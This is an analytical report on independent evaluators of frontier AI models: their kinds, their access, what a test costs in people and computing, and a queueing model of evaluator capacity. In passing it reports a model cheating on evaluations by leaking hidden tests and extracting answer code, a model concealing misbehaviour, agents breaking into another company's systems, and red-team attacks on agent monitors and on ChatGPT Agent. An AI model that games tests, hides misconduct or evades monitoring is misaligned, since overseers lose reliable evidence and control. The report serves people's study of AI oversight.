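# Capacity and funding of independent evaluators of frontier AI models

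## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and the question of capacity

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train some of the world's most capable AI models. Labs test their own models, usually by giving them questions or staged tasks and studying what they do. Some tests measure ability, for instance in hacking or biology. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things outside the assigned task. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that a third kind examines the company's safety procedures instead of the model.

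Independent evaluators are organisations outside the lab that do the same kinds of work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that there are a few dozen of them worldwide. The companies have promised to use them more. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

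The usual argument for outside tests is about incentives. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* in December 2024 that without hard constraints, people in a race can easily persuade themselves to cut testing a little short. He is hardly neutral, since his organisation earns its income from such tests, but his argument holds even if everyone at the lab acts in good faith.

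Apollo Research also gives practical reasons for third-party assessment. A lab may have evidence about a model's safety that it will not publish because doing so would reveal how it trains its models. An outsider can read that evidence and report only the conclusion. Looking for a model that secretly works against its developers also takes skills that building a product does not, and one outside team can apply those skills at several labs. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. Even a good test has limits, whoever runs it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another evaluator, told NPR that it is hard to know whether a result holds outside the test setting.

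### The kinds of evaluator

The best-known nonprofit is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donors fund it, and it takes no money from AI companies but accepts large amounts of free use of their models. Other nonprofits include Redwood Research, which also works on the danger of humans losing control of AI; Transluce, a research group whose head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group; and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology.

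Apollo Research, which writers often list with these groups, belonged with them until January 2026, when it left the nonprofit that had housed it and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that their developers do not share. Apollo Research (2026) gave as one reason for the change that demand for its evaluations was growing and it expected to struggle to meet it at scale as a nonprofit. It raised money from investors, set up a separate team to sell tools that monitor AI agents, and reserved board seats for directors independent of its funders.

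Several other evaluators are ordinary companies. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, Vals AI runs benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks used to compare models), and Irregular tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Faculty is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with Faculty that covers model evaluations and adversarial testing. NPR pointed out that Accenture has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses.

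Governments run their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024, when that institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, OpenAI promised it early access to a model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. UK AISI and CAISI both test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements.

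OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case that illustrates what such a body can add. CAISI's team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. Developing it took expertise in both conventional computer security and AI agents, a combination few organisations have on staff.

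### Four kinds of work

People use "evaluation" for at least four different jobs, which draw on an evaluator's time in different ways.

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its public release, usually within a fixed period of access. METR's *Updates* lists two from 2026, one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The lab's launch date sets the schedule, which can be tight. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say outside evaluators commonly have limited access, limited information and little time, and warn that these conditions can make an evaluation less rigorous.

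In a risk-report review, the evaluator may not run the model. The lab writes an argument about the risks of its models, and the evaluator checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. When Anthropic piloted such a report in 2025, it sent METR drafts with and without the passages it meant to withhold from the public. METR asked for more evidence and received some in writing and some in conversation, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report's section on the risks of AI systems automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a survey about the use of Anthropic's model, which the report had partly relied on, and thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

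Nobody can schedule an incident investigation, because it begins after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR afterwards published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Such work also depends on records that only the lab holds, and METR had set out in July what access an outside investigator might need.

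Embedded work places the evaluator inside the lab for weeks or months, with access to internal systems or staff. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published an account of this work in March 2026, and in October it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. Part of the argument for embedded work is that it can begin before a model is finished. Apollo Research holds that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If that is right, adding staff for pre-deployment tests would not have caught it either.

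### METR's statement of May 2024

The dispute over capacity goes back to a time when outside evaluators tested frontier models much less than many people assumed. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (24 May 2024), Stein-Perlman wrote that many people in AI safety wrongly believed METR had standing access to unreleased models. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release, but it seemed to have had no special access since.

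Six days later Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder and head of research, published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. She wrote that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to suggest that it had. Its 2023 work consisted of informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the labs, and nobody had formally agreed that those findings would bear on the decision to release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which had improvements relevant to the abilities being tested. The team also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task), which might have revealed more of its abilities.

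Barnes also said that METR's priority was the science of evaluation, and that it hoped to write test procedures that a government, a lab or another outside group could run. METR might also hire and raise money to do third-party evaluations itself, depending on whether governments required access, whether labs wanted to work with it and would grant the access it needed, and whether it could find the people without weakening its research. Its size therefore depended in part on the labs, since an organisation has little reason to build a large testing staff for models it may never get to test.

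Giving evaluators access also took work from the labs. Anthropic had said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support on its side. A commenter under *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, who wrote as someone with inside knowledge, described mundane obstacles. By this account, Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment systems, which made it a nuisance to keep a model running for outsiders with proper access controls. Both organisations were also growing fast and kept changing their points of contact.

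### The exchange of October 2024

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new version as more flexible. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post published soon afterwards on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had replaced specific commitments with general ones. This put more weight on procedure, the post said, but the procedure amounted to little more than a decision by the chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer. According to the post, a more ambitious policy would have included strong third-party auditing.

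Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, answered that he knew of no third party able to perform such an audit, and cited METR's disclaimer from May. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to seeking outside experts' views on its reports and was funding new evaluators, but that for now a third-party audit looked to him like "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition".

A reply disputed his reading of METR's statement. METR had said that it was keen to try auditing but that secrecy and poor access had stood in the way. Anthropic could remove both obstacles by sharing models with METR before release, giving it better access and letting it publish. The reply also noted that an outside audit could examine a lab's security instead of a model's dangerous abilities.

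METR then joined in and conceded part of Hatfield-Dodds's point. It said it was "somewhat capacity constrained" and could not commit to thorough evaluations of all the top labs at short notice, which it called understandably annoying for them. It did not want to discourage competitors from entering the field, or to let people believe it had an oversight role that it did not have. But METR thought the labs' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise, especially for work that takes less labour than a full evaluation. Its examples were commenting on a lab's draft policy or test procedure, going through a checklist of good practice, and having one METR employee sit inside the lab and observe. METR said that if a lab entered a formal arrangement and METR then missed some evaluations because it lacked staff, the two would probably say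 publicly that the lab was doing its part and the gap was METR's fault.

Anthropic had an interest in saying that no competent auditor existed, and METR had an interest in saying that the labs were holding back, although METR's admission about its own staffing makes it somewhat more credible. A bigger problem is that no one had tested either claim. No lab had given METR full access and found that it couldn't keep up, so the limit on how many thorough evaluations METR could do remained an estimate. METR's point about lighter work seems stronger to me, because METR would have needed to spare only one person to give a lab an observer.

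Since then at least two labs have given outside evaluators more access. Between March and early November 2026 METR published two pre-deployment evaluations, four risk-report reviews and the two monitoring exercises, all of which concerned Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies have also begun to admit embedded evaluators on a larger scale, though outside researchers criticise the terms. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), some of these researchers said that OpenAI's programme gives much narrower access than its chief executive had promised in September.

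Evaluators need more staff to make use of wider access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now work with access to Anthropic's internal systems. METR's website listed 27 technical staff in November 2026, excluding leadership, so if all six come from that group, more than a fifth of it is working with a single lab. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research's project at OpenAI takes a team of six for four months. Money alone does not solve the staffing problem, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and still has trouble hiring fast enough.

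METR's 2024 ranking may therefore no longer hold everywhere. The evaluator's staffing could well be the tighter limit at labs that offer desks and internal access, but a larger staff would not help much at labs that offer a few days with a finished model, or nothing. Which is now the main limit, the evaluators' capacity or the labs' willingness, and for which labs and kinds of work?

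## What one evaluation takes in time, people and computing

The more work each evaluation takes, the sooner an evaluator runs out of staff. Evaluators rarely publish their hours, so any estimate has to rely on the steps involved and the few engagements with reported figures. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are the most useful cases because METR described what it received and what it failed to settle.

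### Scope and access

The evaluator and the lab start by agreeing on which question the test should answer. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) set out to assess two claims about AI research and development: that using the model would now dramatically accelerate this work at Anthropic, and that AI had already dramatically accelerated it while the company was developing the model. METR did not assess the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) or try to verify compliance with the thresholds in Anthropic's policies. A narrow scope saves a lot of labour. An outsider can learn something about the first claim by giving the model hard research tasks, but testing the model reveals little about the second, which concerns what has happened inside the company.

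Senior staff and lawyers do most of the work of negotiating terms. The Sol evaluation ran under a standard non-disclosure agreement, as did METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Reusing standard terms presumably saves time on a lab's second and third models. A lab working with an evaluator for the first time has no terms to reuse, and the negotiation can take up some of the days before launch.

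The lab's engineers then give the evaluator access to the model. METR (2026) tested Sol through an API, which let its software send requests to the model on OpenAI's servers. It could use the final version and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests that it lacked the usual refusals. In a test of ability, a refusal looks the same as a failure. METR also received the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem, and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report. Lab staff have to prepare each of these, and they may be needed for other work during a launch.

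Labs sometimes hand over an early version of a model so that testing can begin sooner. The evaluator then has to argue that its result carries over to the version the public gets. According to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. A reassuring finding about the stronger version should also hold for the weaker one. With GPT-4 in 2023, the version tested was weaker than the one released.

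METR had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days. Outside testers had about 10 days with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, so the access period has hardly grown in two years, although the models can now attempt much longer tasks.

### Setting up, running and eliciting

The evaluator's engineers connect the model to a harness, the software that gives it a task, carries out its commands and returns the results. METR ran Sol in a simple harness called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its own harness, Codex.

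A new model can break software written for an earlier one. Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that developers could no longer switch off the model's thinking mode, and that Anthropic had changed how software forces the model to use a tool and how some responses are structured. Anthropic advised developers to review their applications before switching to the new model. An evaluator's harness can break in the same way, and a bug in it can be mistaken for a weakness in the model.

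METR's main suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 software tasks. METR used five tasks to evaluate Opus 5.5. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

Hard tasks of this sort can use a lot of computing. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that worked for two weeks on a related contest to reach a given level of performance in fewer training steps. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 AI chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, that is about $42,000, excluding charges for the AI models that powered the agents. This was a research project on idle machines, not an evaluation, and an evaluator might need far fewer runs.

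The two-week duration may be harder to reduce than the cost. More machines let an evaluator run many attempts at once, but they don't shorten an attempt in which each step depends on the one before. If an agent needs a week to show what it can do, an evaluator can fit only two consecutive attempts into 10 business days, with no time left to fix a bug found on the ninth day and run the attempt again.

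Elicitation goes on throughout an evaluation. When the model fails a task, an analyst has to ask whether it lacks the ability or whether the prompt, the tools or the token limit got in its way, then change something and run the task again. This work has no natural end, because a failure shows only that the model didn't do the task under the conditions the analyst had time to try. A conclusion that a model *cannot* do something therefore depends heavily on how long people spent on elicitation. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so a change meant to bring out ability can also alter behaviour, which makes runs from before and after it hard to compare.

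### How cheating moved Sol's result from 11.3 hours to over 270

Once the runs finish, somebody has to check them, because a score of zero may mean that the test environment crashed and a perfect score may mean that the model found the answers. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits bugs in the environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

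METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon. Each task has a length, which is the time a skilled person needs for it, and METR fits a curve that relates this length to the model's chance of success. In a simple form the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

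METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which put Sol's horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

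All three treatments have flaws. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with a skill that the task was not measuring. Discarding it removes data unevenly if the model cheats more on hard tasks, which determine the upper end of the curve.

The estimate can move this far because so few of the tasks are long. Only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and on two of five 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 8.5 hours. If an analyst reclassifies one long task from failure to success, the horizon rises to about 50 hours. If the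 analyst reclassifies a second, the curve is flat and gives no horizon.

A few judgements about a few transcripts can decide the headline result, and reviewers need to understand the task well enough to tell a clever solution from an illegitimate one. If we assume that METR runs each of its 228 tasks six times and that a person spends ten minutes on each transcript, the reading would take 228 hours, or nearly six person-weeks. That would occupy three people for almost all of a ten-business-day window. Automated screening can reduce the total considerably, but I doubt it helps as much with the longest runs, which are the slowest to read and matter most to the estimate.

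### From results to publication

Because the time-horizon figures were unusable, METR based its conclusion about Sol on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. From this it concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That judgement seems reasonable, but it depends partly on numbers from the model's developer.

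METR saw Sol cheat, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these faults were overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported them. If a later model shows fewer of them, it may have become better behaved, or it may have learned to evade the monitoring. More days with the API would not settle which. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot show which is true, because the answer requires deep access to the lab's internal systems.

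Diario TI reports that METR found moderate gains in Opus 5.5 over Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, but no discontinuous jump. METR also saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably avoid on long tasks, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the document a lab publishes about a model at its release, said that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing produced consistent findings.

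About six weeks later METR published a much longer study of whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that colleagues had worked on the study for "the last few months" with deep access to the company. From her reading, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

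The longer study also covered newer internal models, so the extra time does not fully explain the difference between the two results. Still, it took METR months of work with internal evidence to reach a reasonably firm answer on this claim, the second of the two it had set out to assess in September.

The lab checks the text for confidential material before publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about Sol, on the informal understanding that they were checking for secrets and not judging the conclusions. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. For Opus 5.5, METR wrote a draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off the final text for the system card. The card came out with the model on 22 September, so all of this had to be finished before the launch.

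An evaluator can avoid that time pressure by publishing later. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the full version of o1 under 31 January 2025, about eight weeks after OpenAI released o1. The extra weeks allow for more careful analysis, but the results arrive after the lab has already decided to release the model.

### Fixed costs and the cost of each new model

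An evaluator that tests a second model can reuse its tasks, human baselines, harness and secure systems, so it mainly needs more staff time and tokens.

Tasks take a lot of work to build. When METR offered a bounty for them in December 2023, it asked for ideas, detailed specifications and well-tested implementations, which gives some idea of the stages. Each task also needs scoring code that a model can't get at, which is hard, as the case of Sol showed. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This gave significantly tighter estimates for recent models. METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, so it had to work out how much of the change in its results came from the software rather than the tasks. The software's effect was fairly small.

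To set a human baseline, an evaluator pays skilled people to do the task under test conditions and records how long they take. The cost grows with the length of the task and the number of people who try it. Baselines for 20 new 40-hour tasks, with three people per task, would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, or 60 person-weeks, and cost $240,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Paying people for attempts they abandon partway would add to that total.

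Security also takes resources however many evaluations an evaluator runs, because holding unreleased models and confidential documents makes it a target. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later somebody systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but its staff had to investigate both.

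Tokens are the most visible cost of evaluating each additional model, though perhaps not the largest. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Diario TI. If the model wrote a million tokens in each of the 1,368 runs in the example above, the output would cost about $27,000, plus the cost of input. METR often avoids this cost because labs let it use their models for free. But labs can't also supply its analysts, because an outside test loses much of its point if the lab's own staff interpret the results.

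### Why better models cost more to test

Reusing a task suite spreads its fixed costs over more tests, but evaluators save less this way than they would with ordinary equipment, because tasks become less informative as models improve. Once a model solves nearly every task in a suite, the results show only that its ability lies somewhere above the hardest tasks, and the evaluator has to build longer tasks and pay for longer baselines.

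METR's time horizon estimates have become less precise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and the top of the interval was less than five times the bottom. For Sol, seven months later, the top was eight times the bottom even under the standard treatment of cheating. To measure a horizon near 270 hours precisely, METR would need tasks of about that length. If three people each completed the same task, they would spend a total of 810 hours, or about 20 person-weeks, and a lab could release several models while they worked.

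An evaluator can avoid some of this by using a few demanding tasks and relying more on expert judgement, as METR did with Opus 5.5. But the results are then harder to compare between models, and outsiders may trust them less. Zvi complained that METR's findings on Mythos 5.2 read as though METR had been able to run few tests and was relying on something close to anecdote.

Evaluators can also measure effort in money. In July 2026 METR (2026) defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" on an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, as the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent gives better value, and above it the human does. This measure suits open-ended work, which has no clear finishing point. But to find the horizon by experiment, an evaluator has to spend that much on the agent and also know what people achieve with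 the same budget. If a better agent raises the horizon from $1,000 to $50,000, the test becomes about fifty times as expensive. The evaluator could extrapolate instead and accept more uncertainty.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has eleven contributors and covers models that are already public. Its full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

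The number of published tests points more weakly in the same direction. METR lists nine model evaluation reports dated 2025 and two dated 2026. The list is incomplete, because METR also tested Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic cites METR's testing of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out three weeks before Opus 5.5. METR also spent much of 2026 on incident investigations, reviews and work inside labs, so the drop may reflect its priorities as much as the resources each test requires.

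### Person-weeks in known engagements

A person-week is one person's full-time work for a week. The table gives the numbers of people and durations as published, and person-weeks computed from them. Four months count as a little over 17 weeks.

| Engagement | People | Duration | Person-weeks (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, attack on Anthropic's agent monitoring, 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood Research, attack on OpenAI's agent monitoring, 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
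| Apollo Research, project at OpenAI, 2026 | 6 | 4 months | about 104 |
| METR, test of Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | not published | 10 business days | 2 for each person |
| SecureBio, test of GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | not published | 4 business days | 0.8 for each person |
| METR, test of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | not published | not published | unknown |
| METR, study of AI research at Anthropic, 2026 | not published | a few months | unknown |

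The two monitoring exercises come from METR's own list, and Zvi reported the Apollo figures. The computed numbers are based on everyone working full-time for the whole period, which may be wrong for the Apollo project in particular.

Apollo's project takes about 35 times as much labour as METR's exercise at Anthropic, although people call both outside evaluation. The small exercises were still worth doing, since each found new vulnerabilities within three weeks. Their target was narrow, and a person attacking a monitoring system can stop after finding a few good vulnerabilities. Showing that a model is safe requires searching further.

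The pre-deployment tests probably took more work than the table shows. If four people worked on Opus 5.5 for the full access period, its figure would be eight person-weeks, which leaves out the set-up beforehand, any analysis and writing after access ended, and a share of the work reused across models. If the 60 person-weeks of baselining in the earlier example were used for six models before the tasks became too easy, that would add ten person-weeks to each test, more than the test itself.

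## Why an evaluator cannot promise every lab a slot at short notice

An evaluator can start work on whatever day a lab chooses only if it has a team with nothing urgent to do that day. If several labs choose their dates independently, it needs several such teams, and on an average day some of them will have no evaluation to run. A full schedule makes good use of scarce staff, but it leaves nobody free when a lab asks for an evaluation of a model that comes out in three weeks.

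### Launches and published evaluations

September 2026 gives an idea of how many requests an evaluator could receive in a busy month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon also came out that month, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and xAI's Grok 4.7 probably did too, making about seven launches from five labs.

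METR's updates page lists only two of its pre-deployment evaluations for 2026. Anthropic also cited METR's testing of Mythos 5, which came out in June, and the later Mythos models bring the total to at least five. The page also didn't list the capability update by Kinniment and colleagues as of three days after METR published it.

Even five is small compared with the number of launches, and all five models came from Anthropic or OpenAI. But we can't conclude from this gap that METR lacked staff, because neither METR nor the labs publish how many requests METR receives or turns down. A lab may never have asked METR, or may have used another evaluator. SecureBio tested Astra, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design as a second outside tester alongside METR.

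Better evidence comes from a May 2026 statement by Beth Barnes of METR, quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in*. She called METR and similar organisations "woefully under-resourced" and wrote that they were struggling to run all the evaluations and assessments that companies and governments requested. In 2024, METR had said only that it was somewhat short of capacity. Her statement should be read with some caution because METR was raising money at the time, though an evaluator also hurts its standing with the labs by admitting in public that it can't keep up.

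Barnes said METR's staff were also behind on building benchmarks, reading and answering the labs' safety claims, and developing the science of risk assessment. Several of METR's jobs overlapped in the autumn of 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's study of research at Anthropic drew on interviews and on data the company supplied over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR tested Opus 5.5 during that period, and its access to the model must have begun by about 8 September, a week after the launch of the 5.1 models. Between then and early November, METR also published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI, and testimony to the US Senate. If another lab had asked for a test in mid-September, METR would probably have had to take people off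 one of these jobs.

### The chance of having to wait

A simple queueing model with illustrative numbers shows how many spare teams an evaluator needs to promise quick service. Suppose that one evaluator receives a request for every launch in a month like September, or seven requests in 30 days. The requests arrive randomly and independently. Each occupies one team for 21 days on average, though some take much less time and others much more, and a team handles one request at a time. When every team is busy, new requests wait in order of arrival.

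The 21 days are a guess based on METR's 10 business days with Opus 5.5, which come to two calendar weeks, plus one week for set-up, analysis and writing. The monitoring exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI also took three weeks each.

The load, *a*, is the average number of teams at work:

a = 7 × 21 / 30 = 4.9

Utilisation is the share of the evaluator's capacity that is already committed. With *c* teams it equals a/c, so six teams have a utilisation of 4.9/6, or 82%.

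A request has to wait if it arrives when all *c* teams are busy. Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer, worked out the probability of this in the early twentieth century for telephone exchanges, where callers waited for a free line. His result is now called the Erlang C formula:

chance of waiting = Q / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + Q)

where Q = (a^c / c!) × c/(c − a)

The terms before the final Q are the relative chances that no team is busy, that one team is busy, and so on up to all but one team being busy. Q covers every case in which all the teams are busy, however many requests are in the queue. For six teams, the earlier terms add up to 85.1 and Q is 104.9, so the chance that a new request has to wait is 104.9/190, or 55%.

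The mean wait, counting requests that start at once as zero, is

mean wait = chance of waiting × 21 / (c − a) days

For six teams this gives 0.55 × 21/1.1, or about 10.5 days. The formulas only work if *c* is larger than *a*. With four teams, the queue would grow for as long as requests kept coming.

| Teams | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
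| 5 | 98% | 95% | 200 days | 92% |
| 6 | 82% | 55% | 10.5 days | 38% |
| 7 | 70% | 30% | 3 days | 15% |
| 8 | 61% | 15% | 1 day | 5% |
| 10 | 49% | 3% | 3 hours | under 1% |

The evaluator does the same amount of work in every row, so an average of 4.9 teams are busy whether it employs five or ten. Each team beyond the fifth therefore adds one to the average number idle. Eight teams would cut the mean wait to a day, but about three of them would be idle on average.

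Even with six teams, which could do a fifth more work than they are asked to do, a request that has to wait waits 19 days on average, longer than the whole period METR had with Opus 5.5. If each team has four people, six teams need 24 people and eight need 32. METR listed 27 technical staff in November 2026.

Small changes in demand also have a large effect on waits. If the evaluator with six teams gets eight requests in 30 days instead of seven, its mean wait rises to about 43 days. If it gets five, the mean wait falls to a day and a half. One extra launch a month can therefore cause an evaluator that hires based on a forecast to miss its promises badly, and labs do not tell evaluators their release plans a year ahead.

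However many teams an evaluator has, a lab may still have to wait. The evaluator can honestly promise only a probability, such as that 95% of requests will start within a week. In this example, meeting that target takes eight teams.

### How well the model fits

Seven requests a month is a high rate to assume for a whole year. It would mean 84 requests, whereas METR lists nine evaluation reports for 2025, three of which it did without the developer's involvement. The formula also describes a long-run average. If all six teams were free on 1 September, the first six requests of the month would start at once, and the formula would overstate the wait. It would understate the wait for an evaluator that already had a study, several reviews and an incident investigation under way, because those jobs take up teams that the example counts as available.

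The formula assumes that test lengths vary a great deal. If each test took exactly 21 days, the mean wait with six teams would be about half as long. This is a reason to use fixed, standard tests, but labs and evaluators would have to stop when the time ran out, whatever they had found.

Assuming that requests arrive at random understates waits, because launches tend to bunch. METR tested both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the lead-up to their releases in June 2026, and at least some of September's launches fell within days of each other. If the same seven monthly requests arrive in pairs, the mean wait rises from 10.5 days to about 18 with six teams, and from 1 day to 2.5 with eight. Launches probably bunch because labs want to match each other's releases, in which case adding staff at evaluators will not reduce the bunching.

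The queue model also applies only if labs wait their turn, and a lab with a fixed launch date may well launch without the test instead. Erlang's second formula covers this case by treating such labs like callers who hang up when every line is busy. With six teams, 18% of requests, or more than one launch a month, would get no evaluation. The share falls to 7% with eight teams and 2% with ten. Because lost requests leave gaps in the schedule, the six teams would be busy only about two-thirds of the time, so the evaluator could appear to have spare capacity over a year despite missing those launches.

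I think the best objection to this calculation is that teams can do other work while they wait for a lab's request. Evaluators have plenty of work that can stop for three weeks without much harm, such as building new tasks or testing models that are already public. METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 without the companies' involvement, so it didn't have to finish before a launch. An evaluator could keep eight teams, give each one research to do, and interrupt the most suitable team when a lab requests an evaluation.

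This makes it much easier to keep people available, but research suffers when they drop it at unpredictable times, and METR has said that it doesn't want third-party testing to weaken its research. The people also have to be roughly interchangeable, and a biologist, for example, can't take over a test of whether a model can speed up AI research. Incident investigations add to the strain on staff because they are as urgent as a launch and need the same people.

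### When each lab has its own teams

Once an evaluator places staff inside a lab, it can no longer assume that any free team can take any request. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the METR team inside the company had started work. That team and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI have long assignments to finish. They may also have seen things that their host lab doesn't want them to share with a competitor, so the evaluator may be unable to move them even when they have time.

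Suppose the six teams in the example were divided into three pairs, each serving only a third of the requests. The total number of people and requests would be the same, and utilisation would still be 82%, but the chance of waiting would rise from 55% to 73%, and the mean wait from 10.5 days to about 42.

The wait gets longer because one pair can be idle while requests queue for another. In a shared pool, a team that one lab doesn't need in a quiet month can work for a busier lab. Adding staff makes up for the division only slowly. Nine teams split into three separate groups of three have a mean wait of 4.4 days, compared with 3 days for seven shared teams.

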